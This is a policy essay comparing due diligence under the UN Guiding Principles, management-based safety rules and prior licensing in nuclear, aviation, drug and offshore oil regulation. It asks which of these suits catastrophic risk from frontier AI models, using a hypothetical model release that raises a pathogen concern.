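# Due diligence or prior licensing: two ways to govern high-hazard industries, and which suits catastrophic AI risk

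## What due diligence, management rules and licences each require

High-hazard industries are those in which one failure can kill many people or do irreversible damage, such as nuclear power, civil aviation, chemical manufacturing and offshore oil. The state governs some of them through licensing, or prior approval, which means a company may not begin the activity or sell the product until a public authority has examined evidence and given permission. Reactor operators, aircraft makers and drug companies all work under such rules.

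The field of business and human rights has produced a much lighter model. In June 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 principles that John Ruggie, a special representative of the UN Secretary-General, had developed over six years. Under them, a company should continually identify, prevent, track and report its harmful effects on people, a process called human-rights due diligence. The Principles are not legally binding by themselves, as *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the UN's official guide to them, acknowledges. A company does not need permission from any authority before it acts, and it is the first judge of its own efforts.

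Management-based regulation lies between due diligence and prior licensing. It obliges firms to run a system for finding and reducing risk, but does not prescribe the measures they take or the outcome they must reach. Governments now face the practical question of which of the three suits frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The concern is catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or comparable damage that nobody can repair or compensate for afterwards.

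### Three questions inside "process versus outcome"

Comparing due diligence with licensing involves three separate questions: whether the duty prescribes efforts or results, who decides whether the company has met it, and whether that decision comes before the hazardous act (ex ante) or after it (ex post). Existing rules combine the answers in many ways. Treating the comparison as one of process against outcome, where due diligence concerns how a company behaves and a licence concerns whether its product is safe, conflates these questions.

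Due diligence is what lawyers call an obligation of conduct, a duty to make proper efforts, as distinct from an obligation of result, a duty to bring about or avoid a stated outcome. A surgeon ordinarily owes an obligation of conduct and does not breach it if the patient dies, provided that the surgeon operated with the care expected of the profession. A haulier who promises to deliver a crate by Friday owes an obligation of result and breaches it if the crate arrives on Monday, however careful the driving. The United Nations guide uses a law dictionary's definition of diligence as the prudence expected of a reasonable person in the circumstances, "not measured by any absolute standard". How much effort a company owes therefore depends on its sector, size and operating setting, and somebody has to decide whether a given effort was enough.

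The firm, an auditor, or the state, through an agency or a court, may judge compliance. These arrangements are often combined. The US regulator of offshore oil, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, had trouble hiring people who could audit management systems, so it required operators to hire independent auditors. This reduces the agency's work, but the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) points out that the agency must still be able to judge the auditors and the bodies that accredit them, so it still needs expertise of its own.

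Oil and gas also provide the clearest evidence that the timing of a regulator's review does not depend on what the rule requires. British and Norwegian regulators require offshore operators to analyse their risks and plan how to manage them, and the US pipeline regulator requires much the same of pipeline companies. In Britain the operator must set this out in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, and must satisfy the regulator before the work begins. Norway has a comparable procedure. US pipeline companies keep their plans on file, and inspectors may review them, normally once the programme is running.

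Prior approval is more expensive to run than retrospective review. A regulator that reviews plans in retrospect can take its time, but one whose approval the operator needs must give a competent answer fairly quickly or keep the operator idle. According to the National Academies, the British and Norwegian regulators employed relatively large and specialised staffs to oversee fewer than 500 offshore facilities, while the American offshore agency had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000.

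### Four types of rule in one chemical plant

The 2018 report came from a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. The US pipeline regulator had asked the committee to compare "prescriptive" with "performance-based" safety rules. The committee found both labels too muddled to use and replaced them with two distinctions, set out in the report's second chapter, *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*. The first is whether a rule requires a means, such as an action or a piece of equipment, or an end, which is an outcome to reach or avoid. The second is whether the rule addresses a single contributor to the danger (micro) or the ultimate danger itself (macro). Combining the two distinctions gives four types of rule.

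Under a micro-means rule, a regulator might order a chemical plant that stores pressurised chlorine on the edge of a town to fit a particular type of relief valve to the tank and inspect it at fixed intervals. This is what most people mean by prescriptive regulation. The plant's operators know exactly what to do, and an inspector can check within minutes whether they have done it. But the rule is only indirectly connected to the regulator's ultimate aim of preventing deaths, and operators with a better idea may need a waiver to use it.

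A micro-ends rule for the same plant would limit how much chlorine may escape per hour of normal running and let the engineers choose the equipment. This is performance-based regulation in the proper sense. It depends on someone being able to measure the output, and on the output being related to the catastrophe. The National Academies warn of a "streetlight effect", in which regulators limit what is easy to measure although something else matters more. Such rules can also allow less freedom than they appear to. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut one limit on engine emissions by nearly 90 per cent in 2007, most manufacturers had only one available technology that could meet it, so at first the limit worked much like an order to install that technology.

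Under a macro-means rule, the plant's managers must study how a large release could happen, choose measures against it, write them down, train the staff, audit the results and revise the plan. The law does not specify the valve or the hourly limit. US agencies already apply this approach, called management-based regulation, to large chemical facilities. The rationale is that some disasters arise from combinations of events that no regulator could list in advance, such as a valve being out for repair on the same night that an alarm has failed and a new contractor is on shift. The people who run the plant are better placed to notice such things than an official who visits once a year. However, they may lack the skill to do the analysis or treat it as a formality, and the regulator needs enough expertise to tell a serious plan from one that is only well presented.

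Finally, a macro-ends rule obliges the plant to prevent dangerous releases, with penalties or liability if one occurs. General duties in safety statutes work this way, and so does ordinary liability for harm. Of all the rules, this type most directly targets the outcome the public cares about. Its weakness is that it relies on the company's fear of having to pay, and the National Academies give several reasons why that fear may be too weak: managers may believe that the accident will not happen, bankruptcy limits what the company can ever pay, and misconduct may earn more than the penalty costs. The committee adds that for catastrophic harm, penalties after the event can be unacceptable as the only means of control. This seems right, and it rules out relying on macro-ends rules alone for catastrophic risk. Liability may support other rules, but it is not enough by itself because a company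 cannot compensate people who have died and, after a large enough disaster, could not afford to compensate the survivors.

Actual regimes combine the types. US pipeline operators must protect steel against corrosion by a specified technique (micro-means), keep the operating pressure below a limit set by a formula (micro-ends), and maintain a written programme for preventing damage by third parties (macro-means). Coglianese (2019), a law professor who sat on the committee, noted in the presentation *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* that regulators in all the case studies used every type. Detailed rules were about as dense in the North Sea as in the United States, although the two systems differ in emphasis.

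The National Academies committee found that people often call management-system rules "performance-based" when they are not. It attributes the mistake to the freedom that both kinds of rule give firms. A rule that prescribes an outcome lets a firm choose its methods, and a rule that prescribes a management system lets it choose equipment such as valves. But the management rule does not require any particular level of safety. A chemical company that analyzed its hazards thoroughly may have complied even if it had a terrible explosion, while a company that never did the analysis has broken the rule even if it never had an accident. A law described as "performance-based" for developers of AI models may therefore not set any level of performance.

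The National Academies also concluded that claims about the strengths and weaknesses of the types of regulation are too often anecdotal, and that systematic research into which type works for which problem is lacking. In his 2019 presentation, Coglianese likewise spoke of a "paucity" of such evidence. Some studies of particular management rules exist, but catastrophes are rare, and a regulator that prevents one has no way to show it. The committee acknowledged that the case for management rules rests on a presumption that steady attention to risk ought to make disasters less likely, even if nobody can prove it from the record. Data on near misses can help a regulator see how firms are doing, but the committee doubted that they track the risk of major accidents closely enough to serve as enforceable limits. This lack of evidence doesn't show that the types work equally well, but it does mean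 that a confident claim for any of them, including licensing, needs support other than a general ranking of regulatory designs.

### Where each model stands

Due diligence is a duty of effort that the company itself judges, but under the United Nations Guiding Principles companies should also avoid infringing the human rights of others, which reads much more like an obligation of result. McCorquodale and Bonnitcha, in *The concept of ‘due diligence’ in the UN guiding principles*, argue that the Principles use "due diligence" both for a process of managing business risk and for the standard of conduct that discharges an obligation, without explaining how the two relate. On their reading, a company should remedy harm it has caused however diligent it was, and should remedy harm by third parties only if its diligence fell short. Ruggie and Sherman, in their reply, *The Concept of ‘Due Diligence’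 in the UN Guiding Principles*, deny that the Principles confuse the two meanings and reject this reading as inconsistent with the Principles.

The disagreement matters in practice because, if diligence fully discharged the duty, a company with an excellent process and a disastrous product would have met its obligations. The commentary to the Principles warns companies not to assume that diligence will automatically absolve them from liability. But liability is largely a matter for national law, so whether an outsider ever judges the company's efforts depends on the country. The United Nations text calls for companies to assess risks before a new activity or product launch and at intervals afterwards, while any outside review usually comes after the harm.

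Due diligence has a similar form to the macro-means rule at the chemical plant. Partiti (2021), in *Polycentricity and Polyphony in International Law*, describes due diligence as a responsibility that companies carry out through management processes. The National Academies' framework covers only binding commands, so it excludes voluntary due diligence. Once a legislature makes due diligence compulsory, it becomes management-based regulation, and an agency or a court can review whether the company's efforts were adequate.

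Licensing differs most plainly in who judges and when, because the state decides in advance whether an activity may go ahead. The National Academies do not list licensing among the four types. They treat permits and licences as a strategy for securing compliance, which a regulator could attach to rules of different types. Knowing that an activity needs a licence therefore doesn't tell us what the applicant has to show.

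"Outcome-based" only partly describes licensing, because the outcome that matters, decades of operation without a disaster, has not happened when the authority makes its decision. The authority can examine only predictions from tests and models, and evidence about how the applicant works. Aviation uses both. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) explains that common articles such as tyres and seats may meet a minimum performance standard, but the manufacturer must still show that the aircraft complies with them installed, which is evidence about results. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), a rule of the US aviation authority, requires certain certificate holders to develop and run a safety management system, so this licensing regime also imposes a duty of process.

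The models then line up as follows, with liability for comparison.

| Model | What the duty prescribes | Who judges | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-rights due diligence | Efforts | The company; a court where national law allows | Continuously by the company; usually after harm by a court |
| Management rule, plan on file (US pipelines) | Efforts | The company, then state inspectors | After operation begins |
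| Management rule, plan approved first (UK offshore) | Efforts, with an argument that the risk is acceptable | The state | Before operation, with later inspection |
| Licence (aircraft) | Predicted results and efforts | The state, which may delegate some findings to the applicant's staff | Before operation, with later oversight |
| Liability for harm | Results | A court | After harm |

The British safety case has the content of a management rule, but its timing is close to that of a licence, so it need not be classed as either.

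A hypothetical case shows how the requirements differ. A developer has trained a new frontier model and plans to release it next month. The developer's tests suggest that the model may give serious help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen, but they do not show how much it would help or which people it would help.

Under due diligence alone, the developer would assess the finding, choose its safeguards, publish some account of them and release the model when it chose. A management rule with the plan on file would require the developer to follow a written procedure for such findings, and an inspector could later check whether it had. If the law required prior approval, an official could challenge the developer's reasoning and refuse release while the model was still on the company's own servers. Under a licence, the developer would also carry the burden of proof, so unresolved doubt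 about the tests would count against release. But the official would rely on much the same test results as the developer, and a licence does not by itself make those tests better at predicting what a stranger could do with the model.

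## The case for human-rights due diligence

John Ruggie thought existing approaches to business and human rights had done too little to change how companies behave. In his final report to the United Nations, he recalled that by 2007 there were many public and private initiatives, but they remained "separate fragments" and none was large enough to move markets. In 2003 a UN expert body had drafted binding norms that would have placed human-rights duties directly on companies, but governments did not adopt them. Ruggie therefore wanted a common standard that companies, governments and campaigners could use without waiting for a treaty. The Human Rights Council endorsed his Guiding Principles unanimously. According to Ruggie and Sherman, this was the first time the Council or its predecessor had endorsed a standard that governments had not negotiated themselves.

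The main argument for such a standard is that it applies even where governments are weak, unwilling or late. Under the Principles, companies have a responsibility whatever the state does, in addition to their duties under national law. Ruggie and Sherman, who was a legal adviser on the project, ground this responsibility in a social norm. They argue that a company needs a social licence to operate, which is not issued by any authority but is the acceptance of the people on whom the business depends. Campaigns, lawsuits and commercial partners can all threaten that acceptance, so companies have reasons to comply that do not come from a statute. Ruggie and Sherman think that insisting on traditional legal forms helps explain why international human-rights law has had so little effect on corporate practice.

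The standard also applies across borders, which statutes often do not. When the United Nations published the Principles, international human-rights law did not generally require states to regulate what their companies did abroad. Under the Principles, a company's responsibility applies wherever it operates and extends to its suppliers, customers and other business partners. It also covers every internationally recognised human right. A licensing law has to specify which activities need a licence and may miss a new danger, but a company doing due diligence cannot ignore a danger just because no regulator has listed it. The recognised rights include the right to life, so due diligence covers an engineered pandemic, although the examples in the official commentary concern matters such as land, labour and armed conflict.

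The argument about borders is strong for frontier AI, since people in many countries can use a model released in one. The argument about social pressure is weaker. Factory workers who lose fingers can speak to a journalist, and customers can respond. Before an AI catastrophe, there are no victims to organise a campaign, and the company would lose its social licence too late to prevent the harm.

### From assessment to remedy

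In ordinary business, due diligence protects the company that performs it. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale explain that a buyer investigates a target company's contracts, debts and possible lawsuits to decide whether to proceed and at what price. Human-rights due diligence is concerned with risks to other people. A company may build it into its existing risk management, but only if that system considers those risks as well as risks to the company. The work should begin as early as possible in developing a new activity and continue for as long as the activity lasts.

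Under the United Nations text, a company's most senior level first approves a public policy on human rights, and the company should align its staff incentives, purchasing and lobbying with that policy. The company then assesses whom its activities could harm, and how. To understand "the specific impacts on specific people", it should consult those people directly, or independent experts where that is impossible. A company with too many suppliers to examine one by one should start with the places, products or partners that carry the greatest risk.

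Few companies can address every harm at once, and those that must choose should start with the most severe. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediability (the limits on restoring those people to their previous position). If a factory underpays 500 workers for a month, the harm is wide in scope, but back pay can largely repair it. A locked fire exit that kills one worker causes a graver harm that nobody can repair, though its scope is smaller. Companies should also prioritize harms that would become irreparable through delay. Probability is not a criterion in the principle on priorities, so a company cannot use that principle to justify ranking a catastrophe last because it seems unlikely.

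However, the commentary describes severity as relative to the other harms the same company has identified. The test therefore ranks a company's risks but sets no limit on any of them. If one company's most severe risk is unpaid overtime and another's is a pandemic, the test ranks both first.

How the company should respond depends on its part in the harm. The United Nations text distinguishes three cases, shown here with invented examples.

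| The company's part in the harm | Example | Action before or during the harm | Remedy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Its own plant poisons a river | Stop or prevent the harm | Provide a remedy or cooperate in one |
| It contributes to the harm | It cuts delivery times so sharply that a supplier makes staff work through the night | Stop or prevent its own contribution, and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm | Provide a remedy or cooperate in one |
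| It has only a direct link to the harm, through a business relationship | A supplier breaks its contract and passes work to a workshop that uses forced labour | Use its leverage or try to increase it, and consider ending the relationship | None required of the company itself, though it may take part |

Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. A cloud company that rents computing power to an AI developer has leverage because it could make safety testing a condition of the contract. A company with too little leverage may be able to increase it by offering its partner help or incentives, or by acting together with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do. Leaving is hard when the partner supplies something essential that nobody else sells. In that case, the more severe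 the abuse, the less time the company should allow for improvement. For as long as it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing to stop the abuse and be prepared to accept the consequences of staying.

The company next tracks whether its measures work, using numbers and the experience of the people affected. Companies whose operations carry severe risks should also report formally, with enough information for outsiders to judge their response. When a company finds that it has caused or contributed to harm, it should help remedy it, for example by apologizing, paying compensation or guaranteeing that the harm will not recur. People outside the company should have a way to complain to it early, partly because patterns in complaints can reveal problems that its assessment missed.

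Due diligence helps a company defend itself against a legal claim, since the company can show that it took every reasonable step. But the commentary does not treat diligence as an automatic excuse. In a 2010 report, written while he was still drafting the principles and quoted by Bonnitcha and McCorquodale, Ruggie declined to support proposals that due diligence alone should absolve a company from liability under the Alien Tort Statute or similar laws. Foreign victims of abuse had used the statute, a US law, to sue companies.

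### The pathogen finding in the due-diligence process

The launch planned in the hypothetical case calls for a new assessment, which the developer should ideally have begun before it trained the model. Consultation is difficult because almost anyone could be a victim. A mining company can talk to the village beside its mine, but this developer would have to consult stand-ins, such as specialists in biosecurity and public health, which the United Nations commentary allows.

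A pandemic ranks high on every component of severity because it would be grave for its victims, could reach very large numbers of people and could not be undone. Doubt about how much the model helps does not lower that rank. A developer that followed the process honestly could not give more frequent problems, such as offensive output, priority over the finding.

Deciding what to do about the finding is much harder. The developer would not itself release the pathogen, but it may contribute to the harm by supplying the means. If so, it should take "the necessary steps to cease or prevent its contribution". Read literally, this means that the developer should withhold the model if no safeguard can prevent its contribution. Defenders of due diligence can therefore fairly claim that the process includes a duty to stop.

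The duty lacks a test that outsiders could use to decide when it applies. The Principles don't specify how much help amounts to a contribution, how certain the evidence must be, or how much risk may remain after the developer adds filters. The developer settles these questions itself, a month before a launch on which it may have staked a great deal of money. It could follow every step, conclude in good faith that filters and checks on users have reduced the risk enough, and release the model.

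A developer could also conclude that it is only linked to whatever a stranger might do with its model, so its task is to use its leverage over that person. Its leverage depends on how it releases the model. It can close a suspicious account if the model runs on its own servers, but it has almost no leverage over later users if it publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone could download and run. A careful developer would count that against publishing the weights, but it would have to work this out for itself, because the guidance on leverage deals mainly with business partners.

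After release, the developer can count blocked requests and pay testers to try to defeat its filters. These are useful indicators, but feedback from the people harmed would come only after an attack. The risk is severe enough to call for a formal public report, although detailed test results might help an attacker, and under the Principles, a company's reports should not endanger the people at risk. A report that is safe to publish may therefore contain too little detail for an outsider to check the developer's decision. Due diligence alone does not provide for an official who could see the full results in confidence. Remedy after a pandemic would have the same limits as liability.

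### Whether good efforts are enough

A 2017 exchange in the *European Journal of International Law* was about whether a company has met its responsibility if it made every proper effort and the harm happened anyway. It opened with the criticism, described earlier, that the Principles use "due diligence" to mean both a management process and a standard of conduct. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale trace the standard of conduct to Roman law, under which a person was liable for accidental harm if he had taken less care than a prudent head of a household. A court applies such a standard whatever the person thought of his own efforts, whereas a company runs its own management process.

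Bonnitcha and McCorquodale argue that the ambiguity encourages companies to believe that running the process is enough. Their example is a 2012 guide from IPIECA, an oil and gas industry association, which presented due diligence as good industry practice and left out the responsibility to provide a remedy. To remove the ambiguity, they borrow a distinction from international law. A state is responsible for abuses by its own police however carefully it trained them, but it is responsible for abuses by private persons only if it failed to take reasonable steps against them. They read the Principles as drawing the same distinction between harm by a company and harm by its business partners. In support, they cite the Principles' wording that companies should "avoid" harm through their own activities but only "seek to prevent" harm by their partners.

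Their practical argument seems to me stronger than the textual one, since it does not depend on how carefully the drafters chose two verbs.

A company usually holds the evidence about its own efforts, so it can easily blame an accident on events that nobody could foresee. The authors cite the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. They argue that it would be wrong to make victims in such a case prove that the company had neglected its safety systems before it owed them anything.

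Ruggie and Sherman deny that there is any confusion. They reply that companies' responsibility does not derive from states' legal duties, so the law on states cannot settle what it means. They also object that their critics count only two kinds of involvement in harm, while the Principles have three: causing it, contributing to it and merely being linked to it. A company's duty to remedy harm depends on which of these applies, not on whether it did its due diligence. They add that under the critics' rule, a company that did its diligence but failed to foresee the harm would owe no remedy.

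That last objection is only partly fair. The critics had expressly said that a company is responsible for harm it causes itself, even without fault, so their rule could excuse a diligent company only where the harm came through someone else. In *A rejoinder to John Gerard Ruggie & John F. Sherman, III*, Bonnitcha and McCorquodale (2017) complained that the reply had mischaracterised their central argument. They also said that the extent of a company's responsibility for "contributing" to harm was still in dispute.

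Both sides therefore accept that a company owes a remedy for harm it causes, however good its process was. They disagree about harm that comes about through another person's actions, as it would in the pathogen case. If the developer had contributed to an attack, Ruggie and Sherman would expect it to take part in the remedy even if its testing had been exemplary. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale would consider exemplary testing enough to meet the developer's responsibility if the attack counted as a third party's act. The difference would matter a great deal to survivors, but it has little bearing on whether the developer should release the model, because the dispute is about who owes what after the harm.

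Legislators who write due diligence into law have to choose between the two meanings, and Bonnitcha and McCorquodale give examples of how different the resulting laws can be. The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires larger companies to publish an annual statement of the steps they are taking against slavery, but a weak statement can satisfy the Act, and the Act does not make companies liable for slavery in their supply chains. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if it fails to prevent bribery by people associated with it. The company has a defence if it can prove that its procedures were adequate, so a court may examine how good they were.

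### The demand for red lines

Surya Deva, a law professor and former member of the UN's working group on business and human rights, doubts that compulsory due diligence will do much for the people it is supposed to protect. In *Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence Laws in Europe* (2023) he treats the new laws as a step forward, but argues that gaps in them and the limits of due diligence itself will keep their effect small. He wants states to use other regulatory tools as well, so that the law also deters abuse and compensates victims. Even when a company is legally required to carry out due diligence, the people affected can still have little power over what it decides.

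Julia Dehm, also a legal scholar, goes further in *Beyond Climate Due Diligence* (2023). She argues that due diligence is the wrong instrument for fossil fuels and that the law should draw "red lines" that prohibit some activities altogether. Even if a coal company consulted the neighbouring villages, restored the land and reported fully on its work, its customers would still burn the coal. The climate damage comes from the normal use of the product, so managing the mine better does not remove it.

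The red-lines argument needs adjusting before it applies to frontier AI. Burning coal always emits carbon dioxide, but most uses of a capable AI model do not help anyone make a pathogen, and safeguards may block some of the uses that would. A red line around all frontier models would therefore need a different justification. A narrower line could forbid the release of any model that gives more than a stated amount of help with such weapons. But someone would have to set that limit and measure the help a model gives, and the tests in the hypothetical case could not do that. The argument still shows that a company can perfectly follow an instruction to manage an activity's risks without ever concluding that it should not carry out the activity at all.

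Defenders of the Principles reply that due diligence was never meant to be enough on its own. Ruggie and Sherman call it "but one component of a more complex system". The United Nations text gives states a separate duty to protect people against abuse by companies through policy, legislation and enforcement, and its commentary recommends "a smart mix of measures", both mandatory and voluntary. The commentary also warns governments not to assume that businesses always prefer state inaction. Where existing rules leave gaps, it suggests that states consider civil, administrative or criminal liability for companies in war zones.

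This answer is a correct reading of the Principles, and it means that licensing frontier models would be compatible with them. Companies should not undermine states' ability to meet their own human-rights obligations, so a developer would have a weak argument if it cited its diligence as a reason to have no binding law. But anyone who gives this answer also concedes much of what the critics want. If the instruction to stop has to come from another part of the mix, due diligence is justified for catastrophic risk only as a supplement to other measures, and that justification depends on whether states actually adopt them.

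### Current guidance for AI companies

The Principles apply to every company, including AI developers. The UN human rights office has applied them to technology companies through its B-Tech project. The most detailed official guidance comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, whose *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) is voluntary, like the Principles.

The OECD guidance sets out six steps. A company should build responsible conduct into its policies and management, identify actual and potential harms, stop, prevent or reduce them, track the results, report on what it has done, and help to provide a remedy where appropriate. These steps add little to the Principles, but the guidance is much more specific about which companies it addresses. They include companies that label data, make chips, rent out computing power, invest in AI or develop it, and businesses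 in any sector that use AI systems. An investor could therefore have its own reason to ask about the pathogen finding before the launch. The OECD also presents the guidance as a complement to existing frameworks for managing AI risk, which it considers less thorough on consulting affected people and on remedy.

Much of the OECD's argument to companies is commercial. It expects responsible firms to find capital, customers and foreign markets more easily, and to avoid costly damage to their reputations. That may well hold for ordinary harms, but it is less convincing for a developer deciding whether to go ahead with a profitable release that carries an uncertain chance of catastrophe, because a competitor may take the market while it waits.

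The guidance comes closer than the Principles to setting a limit. It covers the temporary or permanent suspension of an AI system, and it advises companies to set their own risk-tolerance thresholds. The OECD describes these thresholds as a way to sort risks into low, medium and high, and to guide the response or trigger deeper due diligence. A developer that rated the pathogen finding "high" would have to examine it more closely, but the rating alone would not forbid the release.

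In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups that took part in the lobbying over the text, calls the final guidance a useful resource but criticises it for failing to identify the many risks that AI poses to people and the environment. This omission matters more in a voluntary system than under licensing, because the company itself decides which risks to look for and when it has looked enough.

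Companies in this system do face one form of outside review, from the National Contact Points maintained by governments that adhere to the OECD's general guidelines for multinational companies. These offices hear complaints about corporate conduct. They have examined and criticised companies' due diligence in various cases, according to TeachBHR's *Human Rights Due Diligence*, a teaching note for business and law schools. However, a contact point cannot order a company to hold back a product, and somebody has to bring the complaint. In the pathogen case, the complainant would need to learn of the test results within the month before release.

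## How nuclear, aircraft and drug regulators decide in advance

A licensing authority can block a product by withholding approval, which no National Contact Point can do. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan's comparison of high-risk sectors, found that government agencies in nuclear power, aviation and medicine commonly define how much risk is acceptable and require developers to show that their products meet the standard. The agencies accept quite different kinds of proof. A reactor's owner calculates how often an accident can be expected, an aircraft maker analyses how each system could fail, and a drug company tests its product on people.

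Regulation also begins before there is a finished product to approve. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from the rules on reactor research, experimental aircraft and new drugs for AI systems that companies use only internally. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the nuclear regulator or an authorisation from the energy or defence department to run a test reactor. A prototype aircraft needs an experimental certificate before it flies, and a company may not give an unapproved drug to volunteers until the drug regulator has had a chance to object.

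### Reactors and "adequate protection"

With limited exceptions, US law forbids making, owning or using a reactor without a licence, according to ELR's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)*, a summary of the statute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, issues the licences. On the older of its two established routes, a company first applies for a construction permit, submitting a preliminary safety analysis that describes the site, the design and the accidents the plant must withstand. NRC engineers question the applicant, a standing committee of outside experts reviews the case, and opponents can seek a hearing. The company then builds the plant and applies for an operating licence, with a final analysis of what it has built. The other route combines the permit and licence in one step. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced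 Reactors* (2026) explains that both routes were mostly designed for large water-cooled reactors.

A company that applies first for a construction permit and later for an operating licence can start building before every safety question is settled. Trade unions challenged this arrangement over a reactor near Detroit. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the Supreme Court held that "reasonable assurance" of safety was enough for a construction permit and that the definitive finding could wait for the operating licence. Justice Douglas dissented, warning that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side. In 1966, after the reactor had received permission to operate, a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant and some of the fuel melted, although the plant contained the radiation. The accident shows that two rounds of approval could miss a simple mechanical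 fault, though it doesn't prove Douglas right about momentum.

To license a plant, the NRC must find that it will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The leading interpretation of this standard comes from the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), a case about when the NRC could order safety improvements to plants that already had licences. The court read the Atomic Energy Act as requiring the NRC to determine and impose adequate protection without considering the cost. The NRC may also order improvements beyond that level, and may weigh their cost against their benefit when deciding whether to do so. Adequate protection "is not absolute protection", so a plant can meet the standard and still carry some risk.

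The Act doesn't define adequate protection numerically. In principles listed by the American Nuclear Society, former NRC commissioner William Ostendorff said the agency has significant discretion over whether a plant meets the standard and can decide case by case. The ban on considering costs is therefore less strict than it sounds, because the same officials decide where adequate protection ends and optional improvement begins.

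The numbers come from probabilistic risk assessment, a method of estimating how often a chain of failures will lead to an accident. Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years, both its backup generators fail in one of every 1,000 outages, and in one of every ten of those failures the operators cannot restore power before the fuel overheats. Multiplying these rates gives 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 accidents a year, or one in 200,000 years of running. Analysts repeat this for thousands of sequences and add the results to get the plant's core-damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that badly damage the fuel.

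The NRC's usual benchmark is one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. For the roughly 95 reactors in the United States, that would mean about one per century. Core damage doesn't necessarily harm the public, because a containment building surrounds the reactor. The NRC therefore also has a stricter benchmark for a large early release of radiation. These benchmarks guide its decisions but do not replace the legal test. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, complained in the 1987 case that the agency's rule encouraged undue reliance on such calculations.

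After approval, the NRC keeps inspectors at each plant and can order changes or a shutdown. No commercial reactor in the United States has suffered a core meltdown since Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and that accident caused no immediate deaths. Licensing deserves some credit, since it forced owners to build containment and backup systems before they could sell electricity. But Three Mile Island was licensed too, and its accident started with a minor fault and a stuck valve, which the operators misread, while safety reviews had concentrated on large pipe breaks. Later improvements came from better training and the industry's own inspection body as well as from the NRC, and there are no unlicensed reactors for comparison.

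The worldwide record is worse than the American benchmark. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five reactor cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Many of these reactors were older designs under other countries' rules, so the figure is not a direct test of the NRC's calculations. It is still a reason to be cautious about any calculated frequency not backed by a long operating record.

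### What went wrong at Fukushima

The multiplication above works only if one event does not make the next more likely. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid, and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of its backup generators and electrical equipment. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. If a single wave can disable every generator, the chance that all of them fail is close to the chance of such a wave.

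In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, the plant's owner, calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, far higher than the plant was prepared for, but the company commissioned further study instead of building defences. The nuclear safety agency, which belonged to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power, did not make TEPCO act. Officials also moved between the government and the industry. An independent commission of the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Japan had a licensing system, but the agency was too close to the companies to use its powers against them, and it relied on the owner to judge how large a tsunami was credible.

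### The US reactor overhaul of 2025 and 2026

American critics of licensing complain that the regulator is too strict. President Trump's executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (May 2025) contrasts the 133 completed reactors authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the two authorised since then that have entered commercial operation. It blames hourly fees that reward slow reviews, and a regulator that guards against remote risks while ignoring the harms of doing without nuclear power, including pollution from other fuels.

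That last point is sound, because refusing a reactor harms health if a coal plant runs in its place. The comparison of dates is much weaker evidence, because growth in electricity demand also slowed in the 1970s and the accident at Three Mile Island put off investors. The two newer reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licence in 2012 and entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Their cost rose from an estimated $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Much of the increase came after licensing, from an unfinished design, faulty components and the bankruptcy of the main contractor.

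For decades, critics have said that the NRC demands too little of nuclear plants or too much. According to the D.C. Circuit, the presidential commission on Three Mile Island faulted an earlier rule for not requiring the agency to consider improvements to old plants systematically. In 1985 the head of the NRC's own reform task force complained that the agency's staff had ordered so many changes that they cost consumers billions of dollars and may in some cases have reduced safety.

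Under the 2025 order, the NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. It may pause these deadlines only if the applicant is at fault. The NRC must also rewrite all its regulations within 18 months, cut its overall staff and keep its committee of outside experts to the legal minimum. It must reconsider the assumption that radiation is harmful in proportion to the dose, however small. In 2021, the NRC rejected petitions to abandon that assumption.

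The President also told the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power in its licensing decisions. Under the 1987 ruling, the NRC may not weigh adequate protection against economic costs, and an executive order cannot change a statute. The instruction can therefore properly affect only requirements that go beyond adequate protection, unless the NRC changes its view of what is adequate.

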